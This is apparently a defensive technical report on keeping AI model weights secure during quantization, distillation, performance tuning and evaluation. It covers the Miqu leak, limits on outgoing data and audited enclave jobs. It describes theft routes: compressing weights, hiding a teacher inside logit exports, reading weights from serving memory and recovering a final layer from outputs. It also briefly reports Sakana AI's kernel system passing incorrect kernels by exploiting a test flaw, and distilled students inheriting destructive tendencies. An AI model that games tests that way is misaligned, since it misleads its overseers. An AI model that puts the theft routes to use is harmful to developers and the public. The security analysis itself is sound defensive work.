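A limit of a twentieth of the original model is therefore almost a fifth of a working copy. To allow only 5 percent of the MXFP4 version, a company would have to lower the limit to about 27 GB a year. Even that may be too generous, and RAND's advice to assume that thieves need only 4 bits per weight is probably not cautious enough. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights can be compressed well beyond what companies need for serving a model.

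A quantized model also needs fewer chips. In MXFP4, a trillion-parameter model fits on seven 80 GB chips instead of 25, not counting the memory for activations. More machines can then hold a complete copy, including machines at organizations that could never run the original. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), for example, studied DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 using public 4-bit versions because these fit on the available chips. The copy of Kimi K2 came from the software company Red Hat, not from Moonshot. Sharing copies this way does no harm when the original weights are public, but a private model can spread in the same way once a compact copy leaks.

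### The Miqu leak

A model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. Around January 28, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of an unknown language model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face. VentureBeat reported that someone posted a link on the anonymous message board 4chan the same day. People who tried the model found it surprisingly good, and on one benchmark it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model. Its prompting instructions were the same as those for Mistral's models, and some users guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

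Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak in a post on January 31, which TechBriefly (2024) reproduced. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". Mistral had retrained that model from Meta's Llama 2 so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers.

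The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral apparently had no plans to have the leaked files removed. Mensch commented under them, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". By then, another user had published an "unquantized" version, presumably by converting the compact files back to a larger format. This can't restore the lost precision, but it makes a model easier to modify with ordinary training software. VentureBeat quoted a machine learning scientist who expected modified versions to appear soon.

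Mistral had given a working copy of these weights to a customer, and someone at that customer leaked it. A cap on outgoing data at Mistral would not have helped, because Mistral meant to send the customer the weights. Requiring several people to approve each copy might have limited the number of recipients, but they could well have approved this one.

Quantization's contribution is less clear. At 4.25 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 37 GB, compared with 140 GB at 16 bits. The smaller version is easier to upload, and many more people can run it at home, which probably helped it spread. But an employee with an internet connection could upload 140 GB without serious difficulty, and the customer might have leaked the full version just as easily.

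The watermark could at least help a company trace a leaked copy. Mensch did not say whether Mistral had used it to identify the customer. Brown and colleagues compared several defenses against weight theft and found watermarking the weights most promising, because watermarks are cheap and reasonably hard to remove. A watermark helps only after a theft, except that fear of being caught may deter a customer's employee. It probably would not deter a foreign intelligence agency.

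### Quantizing without raw access

Quantization suits an audited job for the same reasons format conversion does. Engineers can submit the calibration text and the settings, and the job can run the benchmarks where the weights are stored and return only the scores.

The job could also return enough detail to explain a poor result. Kimi K3 has 92 layers with 896 routed experts each, or about 82,000 experts, according to its Moonshot AI model card. Reporting each expert's output error as a 4-byte number would take 330 KB, which fits within RAND's example cap of 400 KB an hour. If a few layers caused most of the loss, engineers could set the job to keep those layers at 16 bits. The 4-bit version of Kimi K2 in *Reading Between the Dots* already keeps the attention blocks at 16 bits, along with the shared experts, which process every token.

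Engineers have to experiment because the best method differs between models, but these experiments mostly consist of choosing settings. Frumkin and colleagues compared four kinds of mixing, three rounding methods and three ways to choose the scales, which makes at most 36 combinations for a given format. One signed program could try them all. If the time grows in proportion to model size, GPTQ would need about 24 chip-hours for a trillion parameters at the speed Frantar and colleagues reported. All 36 combinations would then take fewer than 900 chip-hours and cost less than $2,000 at $2 an hour, not counting the benchmarks.

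Inventing a new method is different, because every idea requires new code. *QuantForge* describes a cycle of proposing changes to a quantization program, testing them under fixed conditions and keeping the versions that score best. On a protected model, each round would require a review. Researchers can do most of this work on public models, as the studies above did, and submit the finished program for review. The method might then work less well on the protected model, but the job's scores would show this before any customer used the result.

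The greater danger is that someone steals the quantized files. If the job saved a separate MXFP4 version for each of the 36 combinations, it would leave 19 TB of complete models in storage, and a thief would need only one of them. The program should therefore delete every version except the one the engineers choose and, like a resharding program, write only to approved locations. A company could easily neglect these precautions, because engineers tend to think of the 16-bit checkpoint as the real model and of the quantized files as a by-product.

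Copying the files to another data center requires approval, as with any other checkpoint. Giving them to a customer is riskier, because the customer then has raw access and the developer has to rely on the customer's security and staff. Early customers who only want to try a model don't need the files, because they can send it prompts through a mediated tool and get back text.

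## Distilling a large model into a smaller one

Distillation uses a large model, called the teacher, to help train a new, smaller one, called the student. The student has its own weights, whereas quantization keeps the original model's weights and stores them less precisely. Training adjusts the student's weights until its next-token probabilities resemble the teacher's. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes using this method for the smaller Gemini models, those of "Flash" size and below.

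### The loss, with three tokens

In ordinary training, the loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Distillation compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every token. It is zero if the models agree completely and positive otherwise.

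Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far is "The cat sat on the".

| Token | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 |
| sofa | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 |
| roof | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.0851 |

If the text continues with "sofa", ordinary training raises the student's probability for that word, even though it is already too high. Distillation lowers it and raises the probability of "mat". Developers often add the two losses. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed*, generally got worse results from the divergence alone.

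Some methods swap p and q. This reverse divergence, 0.0920 in the example, mainly penalizes the student for assigning probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher.

### Text, stored logits and the student's own samples

The simplest form of distillation uses only text. The teacher generates answers, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. Outsiders can do this through a public chatbot, as US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing in September 2026.

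A company that distills its own model can also use the teacher's logits. A program runs the teacher over the training text once and saves the logits at every position. As *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) notes, the teacher then doesn't have to run while the student trains.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for every token of it, and the trainer uses those probabilities to correct the student. The student also learns what to do after its own mistakes, which the teacher's answers rarely contain. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models* reports that this works better than training on fixed text. But the teacher has to stay available, because the student's answers change as it learns.

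DeepSeek uses on-policy distillation to merge several models into one, so its teachers need not be larger than the student. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then used more than ten of them to teach one student. The loss is a weighted sum of the student's reverse divergences from the teachers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a run with over 40 teachers.

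A less demanding version needs only the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote. The trainer divides this by the student's probability and takes the logarithm. In the example, "mat" scores ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 and "roof" scores ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69. Over many samples the scores average −0.092, the negative of the reverse divergence, but individual scores vary a lot. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this variation often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities across the full vocabulary.

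### What developers keep of the teacher's output

With a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, such as Google's, storing full logits at 16 bits each takes 524 KB per token of text. To save space, Google stored the teacher's probabilities for only k tokens in the vocabulary for Gemini 2.5, but did not publish the value of k. This still makes the training data about k times as large, which Google considered worth it for the gain in quality.

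Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the distillation of Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. For each token of training text, the program samples 256 of the teacher's logits, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and scales up those of the sampled tokens so that they add up to 1. The largest model has 27 billion parameters, was trained on 14 trillion tokens, and takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

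Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions only that the newer model's training was similar to Gemma 3's. It doesn't give the number of logits or training tokens, so Gemma 3 remains the better example.

Dropping most of the logits can leave the student's errors uncorrected. Suppose the trainer keeps only "mat" and "sofa" and rescales both models' probabilities to add up to 1. The teacher's 0.7 and 0.2 become 0.78 and 0.22. A student's 0.35 and 0.10 become the same two numbers, so its loss is zero, even though it gives "roof" a probability of 0.55 and the teacher gives it 0.10.

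In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) proved that this loss never corrects the total probability outside the retained set. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter one, keeping 256 logits. The student gave 7.8 percent of its probability to tokens outside the set, compared with 4.7 percent after training on the full vocabulary and 2.2 percent for the teacher. Adding the ordinary text loss reduced the problem about fourfold, but the choice of teacher and student mattered more than adding that loss. Google mentions rescaling the teacher's probabilities but not the student's, so Gemma 3 may not have this problem.

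DeepSeek avoids losing information by storing the vector that enters the teacher's last matrix. During training, the program multiplies this vector by a copy of the matrix to recover all the logits. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method.

### Petabytes of data for a 54 GB student

Khanbayov and Kurban give the sizes for Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The table uses these sizes to calculate totals for Gemma 3's 14 trillion tokens. It also includes the on-policy method, which needs less storage, at 4 bytes per probability. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB.

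| What the trainer gets for each token | Bytes per token | Total for 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All logits | 303,872 | 4,254 PB |
| The vector before the last matrix | 8,192 | 115 PB |
| 256 logits | 1,536 | 21.5 PB |
| One probability | 4 | 0.056 PB |

The 21.5 PB figure is an estimate for Gemma 3's largest model. It assumes 6 bytes per logit, four to identify the token and two for the value. Google has not published its storage format or confirmed that it stored all the logits. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses 3 bytes per logit, which would reduce the total to about 11 PB. Even then, the teacher's output would be about 200,000 times the size of the finished student.

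The student's trainer needs the teacher's logits but not its weights, so in principle a mediated tool that returns logits is enough. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists existing training tools that can get the teacher's output from a separate server.

The output is far too large to leave a protected system, however. RAND's example cap of 400 KB an hour would allow the export of 256 logits per token for about 260 tokens an hour. For a 2 TB model, RAND's fourth level would allow 100 GB a year. At that rate, exporting the logits for 14 trillion tokens would take 215,000 years, and exporting one probability per token would take 560 years. Exempting this output from the cap would defeat the cap's purpose, because a thief could hide the whole 2 TB teacher among 21.5 PB of logits and increase the traffic by less than 0.01 percent.

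The student therefore has to train inside the weight enclave, as an audited job. Text can go in freely, and only measurements such as the loss have to come out. This is inconvenient because a complete training run has its own loss spikes and bugs, and every code fix would need a new signature, even if the student's weights are not especially sensitive.

A short on-policy run could use a mediated tool without direct access to the teacher's weights, since one probability for each of a billion tokens takes up only 4 GB. DeepSeek's method of storing vectors would be worse here, because the trainer needs the teacher's last matrix. In a model like GPT-3, this matrix has about 618 million weights, or 0.35 percent of the total. A tool that returned full logits might not keep the matrix secret either, since Khanbayov and Kurban cite several studies on recovering a model's last layer from its answers.

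### Guarding the logits and the student

Anyone who steals the stored logits can train a student without access to the teacher. A 21.5 PB collection is an unattractive target because it is more than 10,000 times larger than the teacher, and the thief would still have to pay for the training. Smaller collections are more of a risk. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* calculates that storing 64 entries per token for 100 billion tokens would take 19.2 TB. At that rate, a billion tokens of the teacher's solutions to difficult problems would take 192 GB, about a third of the size of a trillion-parameter teacher in MXFP4.

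A company should therefore keep stored logits in the enclave and delete them after training. Engineers will be tempted to keep them, because they can train the next student on the same logits without running the teacher again.

The company trains the student model to deploy it. To run it outside the enclave, the company needs an approved copy. This shouldn't burden the approvers much, since a training run may produce hundreds of checkpoints but usually only one is released.

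An enclave's egress limit gives the student little protection against theft. A 16-bit student the size of Gemma 3 is 54 GB, about half of the 100 GB yearly limit. Google DeepMind also publishes a 4-bit version of Gemma 3 that is 14.1 GB, and seven copies of it would fit within the limit. As with quantized files, a company that wants to protect the student has to base the limit on the smaller model's size. A limit of 5 percent of the 16-bit student's size would allow only 2.7 GB a year.

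### How much of the teacher's ability the student gets

Google DeepMind has not named Gemma 3's teacher, so comparisons with its Gemini models are only a rough guide. The table shows percentage scores for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and two larger models from the same period.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 89.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
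| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 34.2 | 36.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 59.1 | 64.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10.0 | 24.9 | 44.3 |

Gemma 3 almost matches Gemini 2.0 Pro in mathematics but gets less than a quarter of its score on factual questions. A small model can store fewer facts, but distillation may also contribute to the gap. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) studied a one-billion-parameter student that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Further training with a teacher improved the student's reasoning more than ordinary training did, but improved its factual recall less. The student had already learned most of the facts that the teacher predicted with confidence. For the other facts, the teacher spread its probability over many possible answers, which gave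 the student only a weak signal.

The teacher may also contribute less than these scores suggest. Lu and Liu trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using 24 different teachers. The most effective teachers improved its accuracy on 15 tests by an average of 4.3 percent over training without a teacher. The strongest teacher, with 8 billion parameters, improved it by only 2.8 percent, which closed roughly a sixth of the gap between student and teacher. Some teachers weaker than the student also helped.

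But these runs were short, and Google DeepMind found that a small teacher was better in short training runs and a large one in long runs. Lu and Liu also studied only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Teachers may well matter more in later stages, when models learn to reason and answer questions.

Student models are also improving quickly. Gemma 4's largest model, with 31 billion parameters, scores 84.3 percent on GPQA Diamond, twice Gemma 3's score and well above Gemini 2.0 Pro's. Google DeepMind also trained it to reason before answering, so distillation accounts for only part of the improvement. A company that sorted its models by size would still put the two Gemmas in the same class.

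### Whether the student should inherit the teacher's protection

The main argument for protecting a student as strictly as its teacher is that nobody knows exactly which abilities the student has acquired. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student can match its teacher on a benchmark and still lack other abilities. It is just as possible for a student with a mediocre average score to match its teacher at something dangerous, such as finding security holes. The student would also be easier to steal than its teacher, and a thief could run it on a single chip.

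A student can also learn unwanted behavior from its teacher. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that students trained on ordinary tasks adopted their teachers' attitudes to harm, though more in some pairs of models than in others. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students became more inclined to take destructive actions when instructions were ambiguous, although nothing in their training data revealed this. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes two methods that passed on abilities while greatly reducing the transfer of an unrelated preference, used as a stand-in for misbehavior. The risk of such transfer is a reason to test students before release rather than to restrict access to their weights, because an unsafe model can harm its users even if nobody steals it.

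However, the danger of a stolen model depends on what it can do, whatever its origin. The smallest Gemma 3 model was also distilled from a larger model, but it scores 19.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four answers. Guarding it like a frontier model would waste effort and defeat the purpose of distillation, since Google designed Gemma 3 to run on phones and laptops.

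New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety protocols. The original version also covered models distilled from such a model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). An amendment signed in March 2026 removed this rule (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The law, which takes effect in January 2027, now covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Gemma 3's largest model took about 2.3 × 10²⁴, so a student model like it would be exempt however capable its teacher was.

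The case against automatically treating a student model like its teacher is stronger, but the simplest interim rule is to do so until the company has tested the student. This adds little work, because the student is already in the enclave and the people who approve the first copy can ask for the test results before they decide.

Google DeepMind tests its weaker models less thoroughly, reasoning that tests of a more capable model often provide enough assurance about them. This works only if the more capable model was found to be harmless. When the teacher is kept in an enclave because of its dangerous abilities, the student needs its own tests for them. If the student is nearly as dangerous, the company can keep it in the enclave too and offer it to customers as a service.

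## Making a model run faster: when random weights are good enough

Quantization and distillation make answers cheaper by changing the model, whereas performance engineers try to run the same model faster on the same chips. They constantly rewrite the software that handles the weights. Most of that software takes about the same time to run whatever the weights are, so engineers can often measure its speed with random numbers in place of the real weights.

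### What a performance engineer measures

Chips run a model as a long series of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. A better kernel computes the same result in less time, for example by moving data in and out of memory less often.

A server answers a request in two phases. It processes the whole prompt at once in the prefill phase, then generates the answer one token at a time in the decode phase. At each decode step, the chip has to read all the weights it uses. Suppose a chip holds 60 GB of weights and reads 3,000 GB a second, the speed DeepSeek reported for one of its kernels on NVIDIA's H800 chip. A step then takes at least 20 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens a second. With batching, the chip handles many requests together and reads the weights once per step for all of them. A batch of 100 requests could get close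 to 5,000 tokens a second in total.

Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches to run efficiently. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so a batch of 32 tokens gives each expert only one token on average. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) found that batching can make the experts about as efficient as ordinary layers when developers spread the experts over many chips.

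Memory limits batch size, partly because of the key-value cache. An attention head needs the keys and values (vectors it computes from each token) of all earlier tokens, so the server stores them instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache grows as a conversation gets longer.

Engineers mainly measure the time until the first token appears, the time for each token after that, and throughput, which is the total number of tokens per second across all users. They also track memory use and power.

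### Random numbers of the right shape

vLLM, a widely used open program for serving models, has a loading option called "dummy". It reads no weight files and fills every tensor with random numbers between −0.001 and 0.001. The developers found that this range works for most models without producing invalid numbers. vLLM's *Engine Arguments* describes the option as "mainly for profiling", which means finding out where a program spends its time.

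A model with random weights produces nonsense, but multiplying two matrices of a given size takes the same number of operations whatever values they contain. For a model without mixture-of-experts layers, random weights therefore give nearly correct measurements of memory use, the time each kernel takes, and the time chips spend exchanging data. An engineer can also use random weights to test different batch sizes or ways of splitting the model across chips.

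None of this has to happen inside a weight enclave. The engineer can use an interactive debugger and unreviewed code, because the only things to steal are the software and a description of the model's architecture. A company may want to keep the architecture secret too, but nobody can run the trained model without its weights.

### Experts, drafts and the length of answers

Random placeholder weights are less reliable when the amount of work depends on what the model computes. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's output determines which chips are busy, and a router with random weights lacks the routing patterns that the real one learned in training.

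vLLM's *Token-to-Expert Routing Simulator* ignores the router and assigns experts at random. It can spread tokens evenly or use a bell curve, which sends about 73 percent of them to the middle half of the experts. Neither pattern comes from a real model, but engineers can add their own, including one based on recorded traffic.

The recording has to come from the real model, and its size depends on the level of detail. For Kimi K3, a 4-byte count for every expert takes 330 KB, which is within RAND's example hourly cap. vLLM's *routed experts replay* describes a more detailed record that uses two bytes for every expert a token used. Each token uses 16 experts in each of 92 layers, so its record takes almost 3 KB, and the same cap would allow records for only about 136 tokens an hour. Detailed records should stay in the enclave, but the counts are enough for most load balancing.

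Speculative decoding is also hard to imitate with random weights. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model also adds one token of its own, so each pass produces at least one token even if the large model rejects the whole draft. The average number of tokens per pass is called the acceptance length. If both models have random weights, they will hardly ever agree, and the engineer will measure an acceptance length of about one.

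AMD's *Forced acceptance length* describes a workaround in which the server accepts drafted tokens at a preset rate without checking them. A published figure for Kimi K3 with seven drafted tokens is 3.78 tokens per pass. To match it, AMD's software always accepts the first two drafted tokens, accepts the third 78 percent of the time, and rejects the rest. Including the large model's own token, this averages 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.78 = 3.78, and a test run averaged 3.77. Without this setting, placeholder weights would make the system look almost four times slower than it is.

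AMD's method reproduces the average but not the variation between passes, and that variation affects the slowest response times. The acceptance length also depends on the text. SemiAnalysis' *Acceptance length* warns that artificial text can distort it, because the drafting model learned from real language. A company with a private model would have to measure acceptance lengths on real requests. An audited job could do this and return one number for each draft length. The published list for Kimi K3 has eight numbers, from 1.84 tokens per pass with one drafted token to 3.88 with eight.

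Answer length is easier to fix. A model normally stops when it generates a special end token. With placeholder weights, all tokens are about equally likely, so with GPT-3's vocabulary the average answer would be roughly 50,000 tokens long. Engineers set the length themselves or use lengths from real traffic. The prompt and answer lengths of 100,000 requests take up 400 KB at two bytes per length.

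Switching to a lower-precision format affects both a model's speed and its accuracy. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) compared five models at three precisions. The average time per request fell from 11.2 seconds at 16 bits per weight to 8.1 at 8 bits and 7.5 at 4 bits, and the energy per request fell by about 30 percent. Engineers could estimate such savings with placeholder weights, because the savings come mostly from reading less data, but they would need the real weights to find out whether the answers got worse.

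### Why the values affect a chip's speed

The speed of a matrix multiplication can depend on the numbers in the matrices. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a test by Bhalachandra and colleagues, who multiplied two 16,384 by 16,384 matrices on an NVIDIA A100 chip. With fixed values, the chip did 19.4 trillion operations a second. With random values, it did 18.6 trillion, about 4 percent fewer, and drew 67 percent more power.

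*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that the extra power comes from bit flips. Each of the chip's 3,456 high-precision arithmetic units receives 192 bits at a time, and changing a bit from 0 to 1 or back takes energy. When the same number arrives repeatedly, few bits change.

Higher power reduces speed only when the chip gets close to its power limit and lowers its clock frequency to stay below it. In a blog post on a similar test, Ujeniya found that random data ran slowest and constant data fastest, and that the chip's average clock frequency was lowest for random data and highest for constant data. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse found in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* that changing the values in matrices of a fixed size could change power by almost 40 percent. The running time hardly changed, because they had chosen a size at which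 the chip did not have to slow down.

This is a good reason for vLLM to use random placeholders instead of zeros, which would make a chip look faster and cooler than it is in service. Real weights also look fairly random bit by bit, so the error that remains with random placeholders is probably small. But these tests don't measure that error, because they compared random numbers with simpler ones, not with a trained model's weights.

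Even an error of a few percent can matter, because many improvements are no bigger. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) reports that sending work to less busy chips raised throughput on DeepSeek-V3 and R1 by 1.48 to 4.66 percent. Placeholders can show that one kernel is twice as fast as another, but to choose between two versions that differ by 2 percent, engineers should rerun the comparison with the real weights and real routing. An audited job can do this and return a few timings.

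### How DeepSeek balances its servers

In 2025, DeepSeek published an unusually detailed description of how it serves its V3 and R1 models. It uses machines with eight H800 chips each and runs prefill and decode on separate groups of these machines. A prefill group has 32 chips, each holding nine of a layer's experts. A decode group has 144 chips, each holding two. Both groups therefore have room for 288 experts per layer. The model has only 256, so DeepSeek uses the other 32 places for second copies of busy experts.

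The copies help because a layer finishes only when its busiest chip does. Suppose a layer has three experts on two chips, and out of 100 tokens, 70 go to expert A, 15 to B and 15 to C. If one chip holds A and the other holds B and C, the first chip processes 70 tokens while the second processes 30 and then waits. If each chip has a copy of A, with B on one and C on the other, each processes 50 tokens, and the layer's expert computation takes about 29 percent less time.

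DeepSeek uses three load balancers:

| Load balancer | What it evens out between chips | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Attention work and input tokens | Number and length of prompts |
| Decode | Key-value cache use and requests | Number and length of active conversations |
| Experts | Tokens arriving at each chip's experts | Number of tokens per expert |

None of the three balancers needs to read the model's weights. The prefill and decode balancers use only facts about traffic, which a company could collect without looking inside the model. The expert balancer uses the number of tokens sent to each expert, which depends on both the traffic and the router's weights, so a program has to count the tokens while the real model runs. A version of this balancer, *Expert parallelism load balancer (EPLB) for vLLM*, has an input called "weight", but this means the load on each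 expert. Engineers can improve the balancing method using only a table of these loads. Only the program that then copies experts between chips has to handle the weights, and it can be a signed job like the ones that reshard checkpoints.

DeepSeek also published figures for 24 hours in February 2025. Its servers processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3 percent of them from a cache on disk, and generated 168 billion output tokens at 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user. Each machine processed about 73,700 input tokens a second in prefill, including cached ones, or generated about 14,800 output tokens a second in decode. The service used about 227 machines on average, which would cost $87,072 a day at $2 an hour per chip.

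These figures describe a workload that engineers could try to reproduce with placeholder weights, and the choice of workload greatly affects speed. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second per machine in an open reproduction of the system, about 50% more than DeepSeek. But LMSYS used H100 chips and prompts of 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's servers had an average of 4,989 tokens in the cache for each token they generated, so the higher speed doesn't mean that LMSYS had better software.

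### Kernels written by AI

Kernels suit automated programming because a computer can score every attempt. A test program runs the new kernel and a trusted one on the same matrices, checks that the results agree within a tolerance, and compares their running times. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its system for improving programs with language models, had made a matrix multiplication kernel for Gemini 23 percent faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

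An automated kernel-writing system may produce thousands of candidates, too many for people to review one by one. If the candidates are tested on random matrices, they can all run on machines that hold no model weights, and only the winner needs a review and a signature before it enters the enclave. This is also safer, because a search for high scores can produce programs that score well by exploiting flaws in the test. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI admitted that its kernel-writing system had exploited a flaw in the test program that let some incorrect kernels pass.

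Tests on random matrices can also miss real mistakes. With weights as small as vLLM's placeholders, attention scores stay close to zero, so they would probably never produce the tied maximum scores that caused the FlashAttention collapse. Engineers can add hard cases by hand, such as ties and very large values. Before release, an audited job should still compare the old and new kernels on the real model, as in the parity tests for converted checkpoints.

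### Weights in the memory of serving machines

Each machine that engineers can tune without real weights is one less place where people need access to them. This matters because a popular service keeps many copies of its models in memory. One of DeepSeek's prefill groups fills four machines and one of its decode groups fills 18, and each group holds a complete model. DeepSeek used an average of 227 machines, which therefore held between 12 and 56 complete copies, depending on how it divided them between the two kinds of group.

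*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains why these copies are exposed. A server loads the weights into the chips' memory when it starts and keeps them there unchanged while it runs. Serving software stores the weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so a thief who gets the raw bytes can work out where each layer begins and what shape its tensors have.

The researchers consider three kinds of attacker outside the serving software: someone who controls another computer on the same network or infrastructure, someone who controls another chip on the same high-speed connection, and someone with physical access to the machine. They cite an earlier attack that rebuilt a model exactly by recording the traffic between a computer and its chip.

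Confidential computing, a hardware feature that isolates a program from the machine's owner, helps against some of these attacks. It encrypts data on the way to the chip and blocks unauthorized programs from reading the chip's memory, but the weights in that memory remain unencrypted. Jain and colleagues say that confidential computing increases delay by roughly 10 to 20 percent and that most services run without it. Their software shuffles the weights in memory to make stolen bytes harder to reassemble, and they report almost no loss of speed.

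However, neither the shuffling nor the memory's access controls would do much against an engineer with full control of a serving machine. Jain and colleagues explicitly trust the operating system and the serving software, and anyone who can read the software's memory map can undo the shuffling. An engineer debugging with administrator rights usually has that access.

### When a live service fails

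Such sessions are most tempting when a service breaks down. DeepSeek calculated that its traffic in those 24 hours would have earned $562,027, or about $23,400 an hour, if it had charged R1's prices for every token. Its actual revenue was much lower, because some of its services are free and V3 is cheaper, but a company with more paying customers could easily lose more. If reviewing each diagnostic program takes four hours, a manager will be under great pressure to let an engineer log in to the affected machine instead.

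When a service fails, engineers can often restore it by undoing the latest change or sending requests to other machines. They can then replay the failed requests' lengths, timing and expert counts on a separate system with placeholder weights. This should reproduce many crashes, memory shortages and delays, because these usually depend on how much data arrives and when.

A model with random weights won't reproduce a fault that depends on the real weights' values, such as Anthropic's compiler fault of 2025. A company can prepare for such faults with signed replay tools like the ones used for loss spikes. The hardest faults to diagnose appear only on one machine under live load, and no existing tool can locate them. The company may then have to allow an interactive session, but it can take the machine out of service first, require a second person to approve and watch, and keep the cap on outgoing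 data. A quick first test is to restart the machine with placeholder weights before anyone logs in. If the fault is still there, the engineer can look for it without access to the model.

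## Evaluation software and outside assessors

Many speed tests can run on random weights, but measuring a model's capabilities requires its real weights. Engineers measure capabilities with an evaluation harness, a program that loads a model, feeds it test items, scores the answers and reports the results. OpenAI also uses "harness" for the tools and control software around an AI agent, which can affect how well the agent performs. Most evaluation harnesses can load weight files themselves, but scoring never requires anyone to look at the weights.

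### One question, scored in two ways

Suppose a test item reads "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" and has four answer choices. A finished chatbot replies with a sentence, and the harness needs only that text to search for "carbon dioxide".

A model early in training continues the text instead of answering questions, and an exam question is often followed by another exam question. The harness would find no answer and give the model zero, even if it had already learned the fact. Instead, the harness can place each of the four answers after the question and record the probability the model assigns to it. For an answer of several tokens, it adds up the tokens' log-probabilities.

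| Answer | Probability of each token | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| carbon dioxide | 0.10, then 0.98 | −2.32 |
| oxygen | 0.03 | −3.51 |
| nitrogen | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| hydrogen | 0.005 | −5.30 |

Carbon dioxide has the highest score, so the model gets the point, although it would write something other than these four answers about 86 percent of the time. Each additional token lowers the sum, so some tests divide it by the answer's length to avoid penalizing long answers.

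Log-probabilities also show gradual progress. If a later checkpoint gives carbon dioxide a probability of 0.2, its answer is no more correct than before, but the log-probability has risen to −1.61. Perplexity tests also need log-probabilities, because the model generates no text to grade.

The harness needs four numbers, or 16 bytes, for each question with four answer choices. MMLU, a popular exam-style test, has about 14,000 such questions, so the numbers for the whole test take up about 225 KB. That fits within RAND's example cap of 400 KB an hour. If the harness runs next to the weights, it can return just the percentage of correct answers.

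### An endpoint for every checkpoint

EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open program, can either load a model's weights or send requests to a server that has already loaded them. Developers often load the weights directly because a checkpoint that is a few minutes old isn't on a server yet. ByteDance's platform resharded checkpoints for evaluation about 110 times a day, and few of those checkpoints would ever have been used by customers.

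An evaluation harness is a poor program to give access to weights because it changes whenever someone adds a test, and many tests come with their own scoring code. Inside a weight enclave, each addition would need a review and a signature.

A company could set up an internal endpoint for each checkpoint instead. A signed program in the enclave would load every new checkpoint, give it an address, and unload it after the last test. The harness would run outside the enclave, send prompts to that address, and receive text or log-probabilities. Reviewers would then need to approve only one program, and test writers would no longer need permission to read the weights.

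The endpoint would need as many chips as a harness that loads the model itself, so it mainly adds engineering work. It has to return log-probabilities for text the user supplies, which many customer-facing services don't do. The serving software also has to support a new architecture from the start of training, not just from the model's release. Companies that train models by reinforcement learning have already solved much of this problem, because the model has to generate answers throughout such training.

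### What logits give away

An endpoint that returns logits also reveals something about the weights. The vector multiplied by the last matrix has far fewer entries than the resulting list of logits, so the logits can't vary independently.

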